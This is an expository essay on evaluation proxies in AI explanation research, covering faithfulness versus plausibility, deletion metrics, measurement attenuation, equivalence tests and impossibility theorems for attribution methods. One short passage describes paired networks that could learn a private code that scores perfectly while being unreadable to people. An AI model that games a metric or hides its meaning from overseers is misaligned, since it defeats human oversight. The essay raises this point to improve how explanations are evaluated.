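# Evaluation proxies that are unrelated to their target, with evidence from AI explanation benchmarks

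## What an evaluation proxy is, and what explanations are graded on

An evaluation proxy is a quantity that an evaluator measures in place of the property of interest, usually because that property is hard to observe. Research on explaining AI systems relies heavily on proxies, and an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a framework for testing explanations of language models, shows why. A model labels the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. One explanation method attributes the label to "gorgeous" and "seductive", and another attributes it to "a" and "movie". An explanation is faithful if it identifies the words the model actually used, but those are hard to observe.

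Most readers will pick the explanation with "gorgeous" in it because "gorgeous", unlike "a", is praise in English. That reason has nothing to do with the model, and a network can rely on odd cues. If positive reviews in its training data opened with "a" more often than negative ones, "a" might have moved the score. For this sentence, the evidence supports the reader's guess. When Basu and Chakraborty tested the sentence on Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the method that picked "a" did no better than any of the random word sets of the same size that they tried. But one sentence doesn't show whether a reader's sense of a good explanation is any guide to what models do in general.

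The reader's sense is the proxy here, and what the model used is the target, the property the evaluation is supposed to assess.

### Noisy proxies and orthogonal ones

Suppose three people rate how convincing each of a few hundred explanations is, and we want to use the ratings to learn which explanations are faithful. If convincing explanations tend to be faithful, the ratings are a noisy proxy for faithfulness. Each rater's mood and inattention add random error, but averaging over thirty raters instead of three will remove most of it.

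If how convincing an explanation is has zero correlation with how faithful it is, the ratings are an orthogonal proxy. Using thirty raters then measures convincingness very precisely but provides no better guide to faithfulness. The extra raters may even do harm, because narrow error bars look like good evidence.

An evaluator should collect more data if the proxy is noisy, but stop and look for a different measure if the proxy is unrelated to the target. Many proxies presumably fall in between. They would track the target only weakly even without random error, so averaging helps only up to that limit. A near-zero correlation in a published study isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because random error in measuring either the proxy or the target also shrinks the observed correlation (statisticians call this attenuation).

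Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made a related distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. A clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment is incomplete. It has a bias that nobody has quantified, and collecting more cholesterol readings does not reduce it.

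The same paper sorted evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use. Some have real users do a real task, some have people do a simplified task, and some involve no people and use a formal definition as "a proxy for explanation quality". Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the question of which proxies suit which applications as an open problem. Evaluations with people have remained rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers by keyword and counted 128, or 0.7%, that included some form of human study. Their search would miss studies that describe their participants in unusual terms, and not every paper they found needed a human study. Even a large correction, though, would leave most of this literature relying on proxies.

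### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its importance to the model's output. For an image, these numbers can be drawn over the picture as a saliency map. Some methods delete words and measure how the output changes, some use gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes), and some use the model's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each word. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

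A rationale is a set of words that a person or a method marks as the reason for a label or prediction. Keeping only the top-scoring words of any attribution, without their scores, produces a rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argued against the word "rationale" because it implies that the selection reflects a human-like intent, which the model may not have. They prefer "highlight", though "rationale" remains common.

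Language models also write explanations of their own outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model labeling the sentiment of the review "The movie was boring but visually ok." The model can write out its reasoning step by step, name "boring" as the decisive word, or state that replacing "boring" with "great" would have made the label positive. Nothing in how the model produces this text guarantees that it matches the computation behind the label.

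Finally, some methods work on a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these activations as a combination of a few learned features, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person. In a newer variant, one network describes an activation in words and a second network rebuilds the activation from the description. This method is easy to score by how good the rebuilt activation is, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two networks could learn a private code. The descriptions would then look like gibberish to people and be worthless as explanations, but they would score very well because the second network could decode them perfectly.

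### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These will sound right because the generator learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing ties them to the model.

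The distinction matters when people act on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but false explanation. They suggest that this may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and truth. The problem can also arise in consumer credit, where American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an attribution method that researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed for identifying those reasons in a machine-learning model. A notice that named an innocuous factor would still seem plausible even if a protected characteristic had driven the decision.

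Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not work, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that annotators marked in advance does not work either, because annotators mark what a person ought to rely on, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well. If a model labels a scathing review positive, a faithful explanation points to whatever caused the error, which an annotator looking for evidence of the right label would skip.

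Anyone with access to a network can inspect every weight, but evaluators also need a description of its computation that they can compare an explanation with. Such a description rarely exists, except for models that researchers build so that they know the answer in advance. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies too, each with its own assumptions.

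Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. They did not endorse all three, and the first is clearly weak, since two students can reach the same answer by different methods.

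This affects how to interpret almost every correlation in this field. A study that correlates plausibility with a faithfulness score is comparing two proxies. If it finds no relation, plausibility may be unrelated to faithfulness, or the score may measure faithfulness poorly.

### Two deletion measures

The most widely used faithfulness scores for text come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, score plausibility by overlap with the human-marked words, for instance the number of words that both rationales contain divided by the number that either contains. For faithfulness they delete words and watch the model. Write $s(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text $x$, $s(r)$ for the probability of that class when the model sees only the rationale $r$, and $s(x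 \setminus r)$ for the probability when it sees everything except the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the rationale hurt the prediction. Low sufficiency is also good, which confuses many readers, because sufficiency measures how much confidence the model lost when it had only the rationale. Scores can be negative, and negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the supposedly important words were removed.

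In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, the full film sentence scores 0.78 and "gorgeous seductive" alone scores 0.72. The other scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, seductive | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| a, movie | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

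"Gorgeous" and "seductive" score best on both measures. Their comprehensiveness is still modest, because "witty" remains in the text when they are removed and keeps the model's score from falling further. A rationale that leaves out a useful word therefore gets lower comprehensiveness, even if the model relied on every word it included.

The raw numbers are hard to interpret without reference points. One is the score on an empty input, which is 0.50 in the same worked example. Removing the whole input therefore lowers the score by only 0.28, and the rationale preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of that difference. Another is a random baseline. DeYoung and colleagues scored random orderings of the words alongside the real methods, averaging over several cut-offs from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows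 from another, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.437 against 0.081 for random orderings, and a sufficiency of 0.389 against 0.487. Attention weights scored 0.105 on comprehensiveness, barely better than random, and 0.583 on sufficiency, which is worse than random.

Deletion also leaves fragments such as "gorgeous seductive", and a model that has rarely processed such fragments may lose confidence for that reason alone. In their example, Basu and Chakraborty also fill the gaps with words from other texts, which gives "gorgeous a seductive an". The same rationale then scores 0.61 and preserves 39% of the signal, and they downgrade it from faithful to weakly faithful. When DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Shanklin and colleagues have since proved that the two scores can rank two explanations of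 the same prediction in opposite orders.

### Unrelated to what, where, and across what

A proxy can be called orthogonal only in relation to a particular target. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions. Plausibility is therefore an excellent guide to whether the model is right, but it gives no information about which words the model used, since every highlight is random. An evaluator who wants to help users decide would keep plausibility as a measure, while one who audits the model's reasons would have to reject it.

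The relation between a proxy and its target can also depend on the population, as the ERASER results illustrate. On film reviews, attention agrees best with human-marked words, followed by gradients and then LIME, but on comprehensiveness the order is reversed. On e-SNLI, with the same type of model and the same methods, LIME ranks first on both measures, gradients second and attention last. Three methods are far too few to establish a correlation in either direction, and LIME may have an advantage on comprehensiveness because it also works by altering the input. Still, pooling datasets like these could easily show no correlation while concealing a positive relation in one and a negative relation in the other.

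The correlation also depends on the unit of analysis, which can be single examples, explanation methods or whole models. Suppose method A gives more plausible and more faithful explanations on average than method B, but within each method the plausible explanations are no more faithful than the rest. The correlation across individual explanations from method A will then be zero, while the correlation across the averages of many such methods may be strong. A developer choosing a method from a leaderboard needs the correlation across methods, but a loan applicant with a single notice needs the correlation across examples, which a good leaderboard result does not establish.

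## How to tell a noisy measure from an unrelated one

### How random error shrinks a correlation

Suppose one rater scores how convincing each of a few hundred explanations is, and a deletion test scores how faithful each one is. Psychologists model scores like these as a true value plus an error:

$$P' = P + e_P \qquad\qquad T' = T + e_T$$

$P$ is the average rating that an explanation would get from an unlimited number of raters, and $P'$ is the rating that this one rater gave it. $T$ is the score that the faithfulness test would give the explanation without random error, which may still differ from its actual faithfulness, and $T'$ is the score that the test gave. The model's assumptions are that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with $P$, with $T$ and with each other.

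A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The errors leave the covariance alone, because they don't move together with anything. But they spread both sets of scores out, so the standard deviations grow and the correlation shrinks. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is not error, which means that the true values have √reliability times the standard deviation of the observed ones. Putting this together gives the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

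$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_P \times \text{reliability}_T}$$

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the ratings and 0.5 for the test, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.27. Most readers would call that weak, although the true correlation is fairly strong.

Averaging several raters helps. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

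$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Six raters therefore lift the reliability from 0.4 to 2.4/3, or 0.8.

| Raters per explanation | Reliability of the ratings | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 | Observed correlation if the true one is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |

Adding raters can raise the correlation to at most 0.42, because the faithfulness test stays as noisy as before. If the proxy is unrelated to its target, more raters won't raise it, apart from sampling error. An evaluator can therefore tell a noisy proxy from an unrelated one by hiring more raters and checking whether the correlation rises as the formula predicts.

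Rating more explanations is different from rating each one more often. Yule pointed out in *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* that a larger sample does not remove the shrinkage. With ten thousand explanations rated once each, the estimate would be very precise, but it would still be 0.27.

### Correcting for error, and what counts as error

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula undoes the shrinkage, so 0.27 / √0.2 gives about 0.6 again. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* summarises cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. The correction does not improve the measures, so a developer who uses noisy ratings to pick explanations is still relying on noisy ratings. Corrected correlations are also unsuitable for significance tests. But Muchinsky thought the correction could show whether a correlation is low because of measurement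 error or because the two measures are unrelated.

That is optimistic when the observed correlation is close to zero. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15. With the reliabilities above, the corrected estimate is 0.11 and the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.34. The correction widens the interval as well as raising the estimate, and the result is consistent with either an unrelated proxy or a modestly useful one. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the reliabilities as known when they were also estimated. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, proposed a more cautious method, whose intervals contain the true value far more often when samples are small.

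Researchers usually estimate reliability by splitting the data. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), for example, computes split-half reliability by correlating the scores from one half of the measurements with those from the other, then applies the Spearman–Brown correction because each half contains only half the measurements. Another common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, uses the agreement among all the items in a questionnaire, but it is unstable when the questionnaire is short. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how psychological scales correlate in people's answers and in language models' answers, and corrects the human correlations for attenuation. When it moved from seven whole scales to sixteen subscales, some with only two items, its corrected results changed with the minimum reliability it required.

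A fixed model gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a deletion test on the same explanation gives an identical score and an apparent reliability of 1. But filling the gaps differently can change the score, as it did in Basu and Chakraborty's film example. Repeating a measurement is only informative if the repeat varies the choices that were arbitrary the first time, such as how the gaps were filled.

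In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to test a metric's reliability other than repeating the measurement. They trained a small image classifier and scored four saliency methods, along with an edge detector that ignores the network. To compute the scores, they replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours and measured how the classifier's output changed. They then checked whether the same saliency method scored best across images, treating each image as a rater, and whether scores from different metrics were correlated over the same saliency maps. The metrics were often unreliable on individual maps, depended on details such as the replacement colour, and did not appear to measure a single notion of faithfulness.

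Some of the disagreement between images may be real, since a method can be more faithful on one image than on another. The disagreement between metrics matters more here. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several metrics and how they disagree, which seems right. Averaging the metrics into one score would be riskier, because the Spearman–Brown formula applies only when the added measurements measure the same thing.

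It also helps to know where the error comes from. Mechanistic Validity, a website on measurement standards for research into networks' internal workings, separates variation due to the choice of prompts from variation due to the random seed. If a score has a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts, doubling the number of prompts should raise the reliability to 0.75. If most of the variation comes from the seed, more prompts won't help much, even though the proxy may be good.

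### What an unrelated proxy costs

Suppose a developer builds 100 explanation systems, scores them all on a proxy and ships the highest scorer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on the proxy. Its expected advantage on the target is about 2.5$r$ standard deviations, where $r$ is the correlation between the measured proxy scores and the target itself.

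At $r$ = 0.3 the developer gains 0.75 standard deviations, enough to move an average system past about three quarters of its competitors. At $r$ = 0 the developer gains nothing and would do as well choosing a system at random. The winner's proxy score is 2.5 standard deviations above average in both cases, so the leaderboard doesn't show the difference.

With a true correlation of 0.6 and ratings of reliability 0.4, the relevant $r$ is 0.6 × √0.4, or 0.38, and the gain is 0.95 standard deviations. With six raters, the gain rises to about 1.35. Noise in the faithfulness test does not affect this gain, because the developer does not use that test to choose a system. A validation study that reports an observed correlation of 0.27 therefore understates how useful the ratings are for making that choice.

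This assumes that the relation holds among the highest scores. A developer who tries 10,000 systems will reach proxy scores that few validation studies have covered, and the formula might not apply there.

### When a null result means something

Suppose a study of 30 explanations finds a correlation of 0.02 between convincingness and faithfulness, which is not significantly different from zero. Does this show that convincingness is unrelated to faithfulness?

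A study with noisy measures can miss a real correlation. If the true correlation were 0.6 and the measures' reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation would be 0.27. A study of 30 explanations would find a significant correlation only about 30% of the time, and it would need about 105 explanations to have an 80% chance. With error-free measures, about 20 would be enough.

This mistake is common in psychology. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one journal, and in almost all of them the authors had inferred it from a non-significant result. No study can show that a correlation is exactly zero. What a study can do is rule out correlations big enough to matter. The researcher states the smallest correlation of interest in advance, say 0.1, and tests whether the data exclude everything above 0.1 and everything below −0.1.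 In practice this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those bounds. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.) Intervals for correlations come from Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.02 among 30 explanations, the 90% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.32, which includes the 0.27 that the noisy but useful ratings would produce. With 1,000 explanations, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.07, and the researcher could reject any correlation outside ±0.1.

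A result can also differ from zero and still be too small to matter. In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lakens gives the example of two groups of 15 people whose average mood differs by 0.32 points, in a study where anything under half a point is negligible. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the data are inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, it runs from just above −0.50 to −0.14, which excludes zero but stays within the negligible range. Large studies of proxies will often produce results like this, because most variables in big observational datasets are slightly related. Lakens notes that correlations below 0.1 are common for uninteresting reasons.

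A developer can use the selection formula to set the bound. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.1, picking the system with the highest proxy score out of 100 gives an expected gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation on the target. The developer can then decide whether that gain justifies the cost of collecting ratings.

Measurement error pulls observed correlations toward zero, so a researcher needs a much larger sample to show that the true correlation is negligible. Without measurement error, ruling out a correlation beyond ±0.2 with 80% power takes about 210 explanations if the true value is zero. If the measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.09, so the researcher has to rule out observed correlations beyond ±0.09, which takes about 1,070 explanations.

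*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics for generated text, reports that many studies found no correlation or inconsistent correlations between the metrics and human judgment, and that researchers who calculated confidence intervals for summarisation metrics got wide ones. For research on networks' internals, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid even if a researcher watches the results come in and decides when to stop. With these intervals, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. Explanation research also needs confidence intervals for its near-zero correlations, such as the one Basu and Chakraborty found between faithfulness and agreement with human-marked words, and for reports that convincing explanations are no better at helping readers predict a model's behaviour.

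### Zeros that more precision won't fix

A big study with reliable measures can still find a misleading zero. One cause is a restricted range. If nearly every explanation in a study is excellent, little variation remains for a proxy to track. For a linear relation, if a study covers only a fraction $u$ of the proxy's usual standard deviation, the correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

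A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35 when $u$ is a half and to 0.15 when $u$ is a fifth. Reliability also falls, because the random error stays the same size while the real differences shrink. Ratings with a reliability of 0.8 in a mixed group would have a reliability of 0.5 in a group with half the spread in true values.

*Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023), a paper on systems that correct false claims, reports low correlations between all its automatic metrics and people's judgments of whether the output was intelligible. This may be entirely because nearly all the outputs were intelligible, so the judgments hardly varied. Correlations can also be low when performance is near chance. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* compares an information-based score for AI judges with the judges' accuracy, across differently worded prompts. In an early run, there was a correlation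 of 0.39 on creative writing, 0.11 on mathematics and none on humour or press releases. But the judges were no more accurate than chance on humour and press releases, so there was hardly any accuracy for the score to track.

Whether a restricted range is a flaw depends on what the proxy is for. A developer choosing between the five best methods needs a proxy that can tell those five apart, and a high correlation across a mix of good and terrible methods is little evidence that it can. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) therefore recommends testing metrics on state-of-the-art systems, which are likely to be close in quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that improvements of the size papers commonly report may not predict what human judges would prefer.

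Opposite correlations in two subgroups can also cancel when the subgroups are pooled. Suppose convincing explanations tend to be faithful when the model is right, because it used the same evidence a person would, and unfaithful when the model is wrong. If the correlation is 0.5 on right answers and −0.5 on wrong ones, with equal numbers and similar averages and spreads, the pooled correlation is zero. If the model is right 85% of the time, the pooled correlation is about 0.35. The proxy carries information in each of these cases, but a user would need to know whether the model is right to use it, and that is often what the user is trying to find out.

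A third possibility is that the measure and its target have a curved relation. Suppose that explanations of one, two, three, four and five sentences help users by 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2 points, because short ones leave things out and long ones make the main point hard to find. The linear and rank correlations between length and helpfulness are both exactly zero. Length is therefore orthogonal to helpfulness in the statistical sense, but anyone who saw a scatter plot could still use length to choose an explanation.

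### Examples, methods and models

Changing the unit of analysis can raise a correlation from 0 to 1. In this invented study, three explanation methods each explain four predictions. Each cell gives plausibility, then faithfulness.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Method B | 4, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
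| Method C | 6, 6 | 6, 8 | 8, 6 | 8, 8 | 7, 7 |

Plausibility and faithfulness have a correlation of 0 within each method, 1 across the three method averages, and 0.73 if we pool all twelve pairs.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, studied this choice for metrics that grade generated text. Researchers can correlate metric and human scores across inputs within each system, across systems within each input, across system averages, or across all scores pooled together. They combined these four groupings with three correlation coefficients and applied all twelve combinations to 32 metrics. On a standard summarisation dataset, switching between any two combinations changed which metrics looked best, and changing the grouping had the largest effect. Pooling all scores and using the Pearson coefficient distinguished best between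 metrics and gave the most stable rankings when they split the data in half. That is a good reason to use it for comparing metrics, but a stable correlation doesn't necessarily answer a particular user's question. The pooled 0.73 in the table doesn't apply to a developer choosing a method or to someone with a single explanation.

Correlations across methods are also imprecise because there are so few methods. The datasets that Gao and colleagues used cover between 5 and 16 systems. With 16 systems, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.50, and with five, from about −0.88 to 0.88. Thousands of examples per system don't help much, since they only make each system's average more precise.

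The correlation can also be computed across models. Larger models might produce explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, which would create a strong correlation across models even if convincingness were useless for comparing explanation methods on any one model.

### Separating the property from the way of measuring it

All the statistics so far treat error as random, but measures can also share errors. If the same AI judge rates both plausibility and faithfulness, and gives fluent prose higher scores on both, the two ratings will correlate whether or not the properties do. Repeating the ratings would strengthen that correlation.

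Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, designed a check for this in psychology. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and lists every correlation. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too much. The figures below, which Campbell and Fiske reprinted, come from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and took a word-association test. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

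| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a matrix. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. They should correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method, and more than measures of different traits that share a method. The traits should also correlate with one another in the same pattern across methods.

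Classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy correlate at only 0.13 with a word test of courtesy, but at 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty. Even the honesty ratings correlate slightly more with the courtesy test (0.14) than the courtesy ratings do. The word test is very unreliable, which explains some of this, but correcting for unreliability in the measures only raises 0.13 to about 0.27, while it raises 0.74 to about 0.91. The classmates seem to have rated how much they liked each child.

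Someone who had only the 0.74 might have concluded that courteous children are honest. Scores in explanation research can mislead in similar ways. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both start from the model's confidence in its prediction on the full text, so a very confident prediction has more room to fall on both. This shared starting point will produce some correlation between the two scores.

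Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that a zero correlation can arise when a relation between the traits and a relation between the methods cancel out. Rationale length could cause such a cancellation. Deleting more words usually hurts a prediction more, so long rationales tend to score high on comprehensiveness. They also tend to overlap poorly with short human rationales, because each extra word lowers the overlap score. Even if plausible rationales were more faithful at any given length, a study that mixed lengths could find no correlation. Correcting for attenuation would not change that result, but comparing rationales of equal length would reveal the relation.

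Researchers have recently started to apply the matrix to AI. Mechanistic Validity proposes it for circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. The circuits that two methods find for the same task should be more alike than the circuits that one method finds for two different tasks. If they aren't, the supposed circuit may partly be a product of the search method.

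In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest application so far, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model, a sensible guard against ceiling effects, and another four that were sensitive to answer formatting. Then they correlated the model rankings from the remaining 48.

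Capability benchmarks correlated with one another, but often as strongly across concepts as within them, so a "knowledge" benchmark and a "reasoning" benchmark may measure much the same thing. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly or not at all. When Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate, format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text with an AI judge) mattered more than concept. A shared format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for a shared concept. When they classified formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

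One question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were 0.15 stronger than its correlations with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers who report only this score as evidence about bias may mostly be reporting how well their models reason.

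Desai and colleagues interpret the weak agreement among safety benchmarks more cautiously. Their analysis did not control for general ability, which may drive many of the correlations, and "bias" may cover several properties that need not correlate. Similarly, the Apgar score for newborns adds up five signs that need not correlate, and doctors don't consider this a flaw.

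## Proof that attribution scores can say nothing about a model's behaviour

A correlation study can only estimate how well a proxy tracks its target. Attribution scores, however, are mathematical functions of the model, so researchers can sometimes prove that the scores can't be used to answer a particular question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a group of methods, including two of the most popular, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing when used to work out how a model behaves near a given input.

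### Completeness and linearity

Both methods compare the model's output on an input $x$ with a baseline. Integrated Gradients takes a baseline input $b$, such as an average case, moves in a straight line from $b$ to $x$, and adds up the gradient of each feature along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with every feature hidden, fills the hidden features with values from a dataset, and reveals the true values one at a time. The function $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are revealed. The score of feature $i$ is the average of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, where $S$ is the set of features revealed before $i$.

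An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline value:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \text{baseline value}$$

It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

Integrated Gradients is complete because its scores for all features add up to the total change in output along the line from $b$ to $x$, which is $f(x) - f(b)$. SHAP is complete because revealing the features one at a time, in any order, takes the output from its average with every feature hidden to $f(x)$ with every feature revealed. Both methods are linear because they use only derivatives, integrals and averages, which can be computed for two models separately and then added.

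SHAP also has a conditional version, which fills hidden features only with values that are likely given the revealed ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers state which version they compute, since the two measure different things whenever features are correlated. The argument below is about the version described above, which most people use.

### The case of one input

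If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal $f(x)$ minus the baseline value, so nothing else about the model can affect the score.

Suppose three lending models use only an applicant's income. The baseline applicant earns \$30,000, and the applicant who wants an explanation earns \$50,000. Each model's output changes in a straight line between the incomes in the table and continues in the same direction above \$50,000.

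| Model | Output at \$30,000 | Output at \$40,000 | Output at \$50,000 | Score for income | If the applicant earned a little more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.4 | Output rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.4 | Output falls |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | No change |

The score is +0.4 for all three models, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether earning more would help, hurt or do nothing. The scores are exact, so computing them more carefully would not change this.

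### Any number of inputs

The same thing can happen with many features, for example when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear, so the model's scores are the sum of the scores for the separate functions. Both methods give zero to any feature that a function ignores, so the score for income is $g(\text{income})$ minus the baseline value of $g$, as in the one-input case.

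We can now redraw $g$ near the applicant's income in any way we like, as long as we keep its value at exactly that income. If this changes the baseline value, we can alter $g$ at distant incomes to restore it. No score changes, but the model's behaviour near the applicant is completely different.

This construction requires a question that concerns only the model's behaviour near $x$, a baseline that depends on some inputs further away, and a class of possible models rich enough that behaviour near $x$ doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes moderately rich and note that neural networks easily qualify. Linear models don't, because changing the slope in one place changes it everywhere. If we know that a model is linear, the score is the slope times the distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance recovers the slope.

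"No better than random guessing" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a test looks at the scores and answers "rising" or "not rising". Its true-positive rate is how often it answers "rising" when the output does rise, and its true-negative rate is how often it answers "not rising" when the output doesn't. Models A and B have the same score, so the test must answer "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is then right with probability $p$ on A and $1-p$ on B. If we take each rate for the model on which the test does worst, we get

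$$\text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} \le 1$$

A coin that comes up "rising" with probability $p$ also gets a total of 1, while a perfect test gets 2. The limit applies to every test that relies on the scores, so a better threshold or another network trained to interpret the scores won't remove it.

### What people want to know from the scores

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to several tasks. One is to determine whether the output stays nearly constant or changes substantially when one feature moves a short distance from $x$. Complete and linear methods can fail at this, but the plain gradient succeeds if the distance is short enough for the model to be nearly linear over it. In the lending example, the gradients at \$50,000 are positive for A, negative for B and zero for C.

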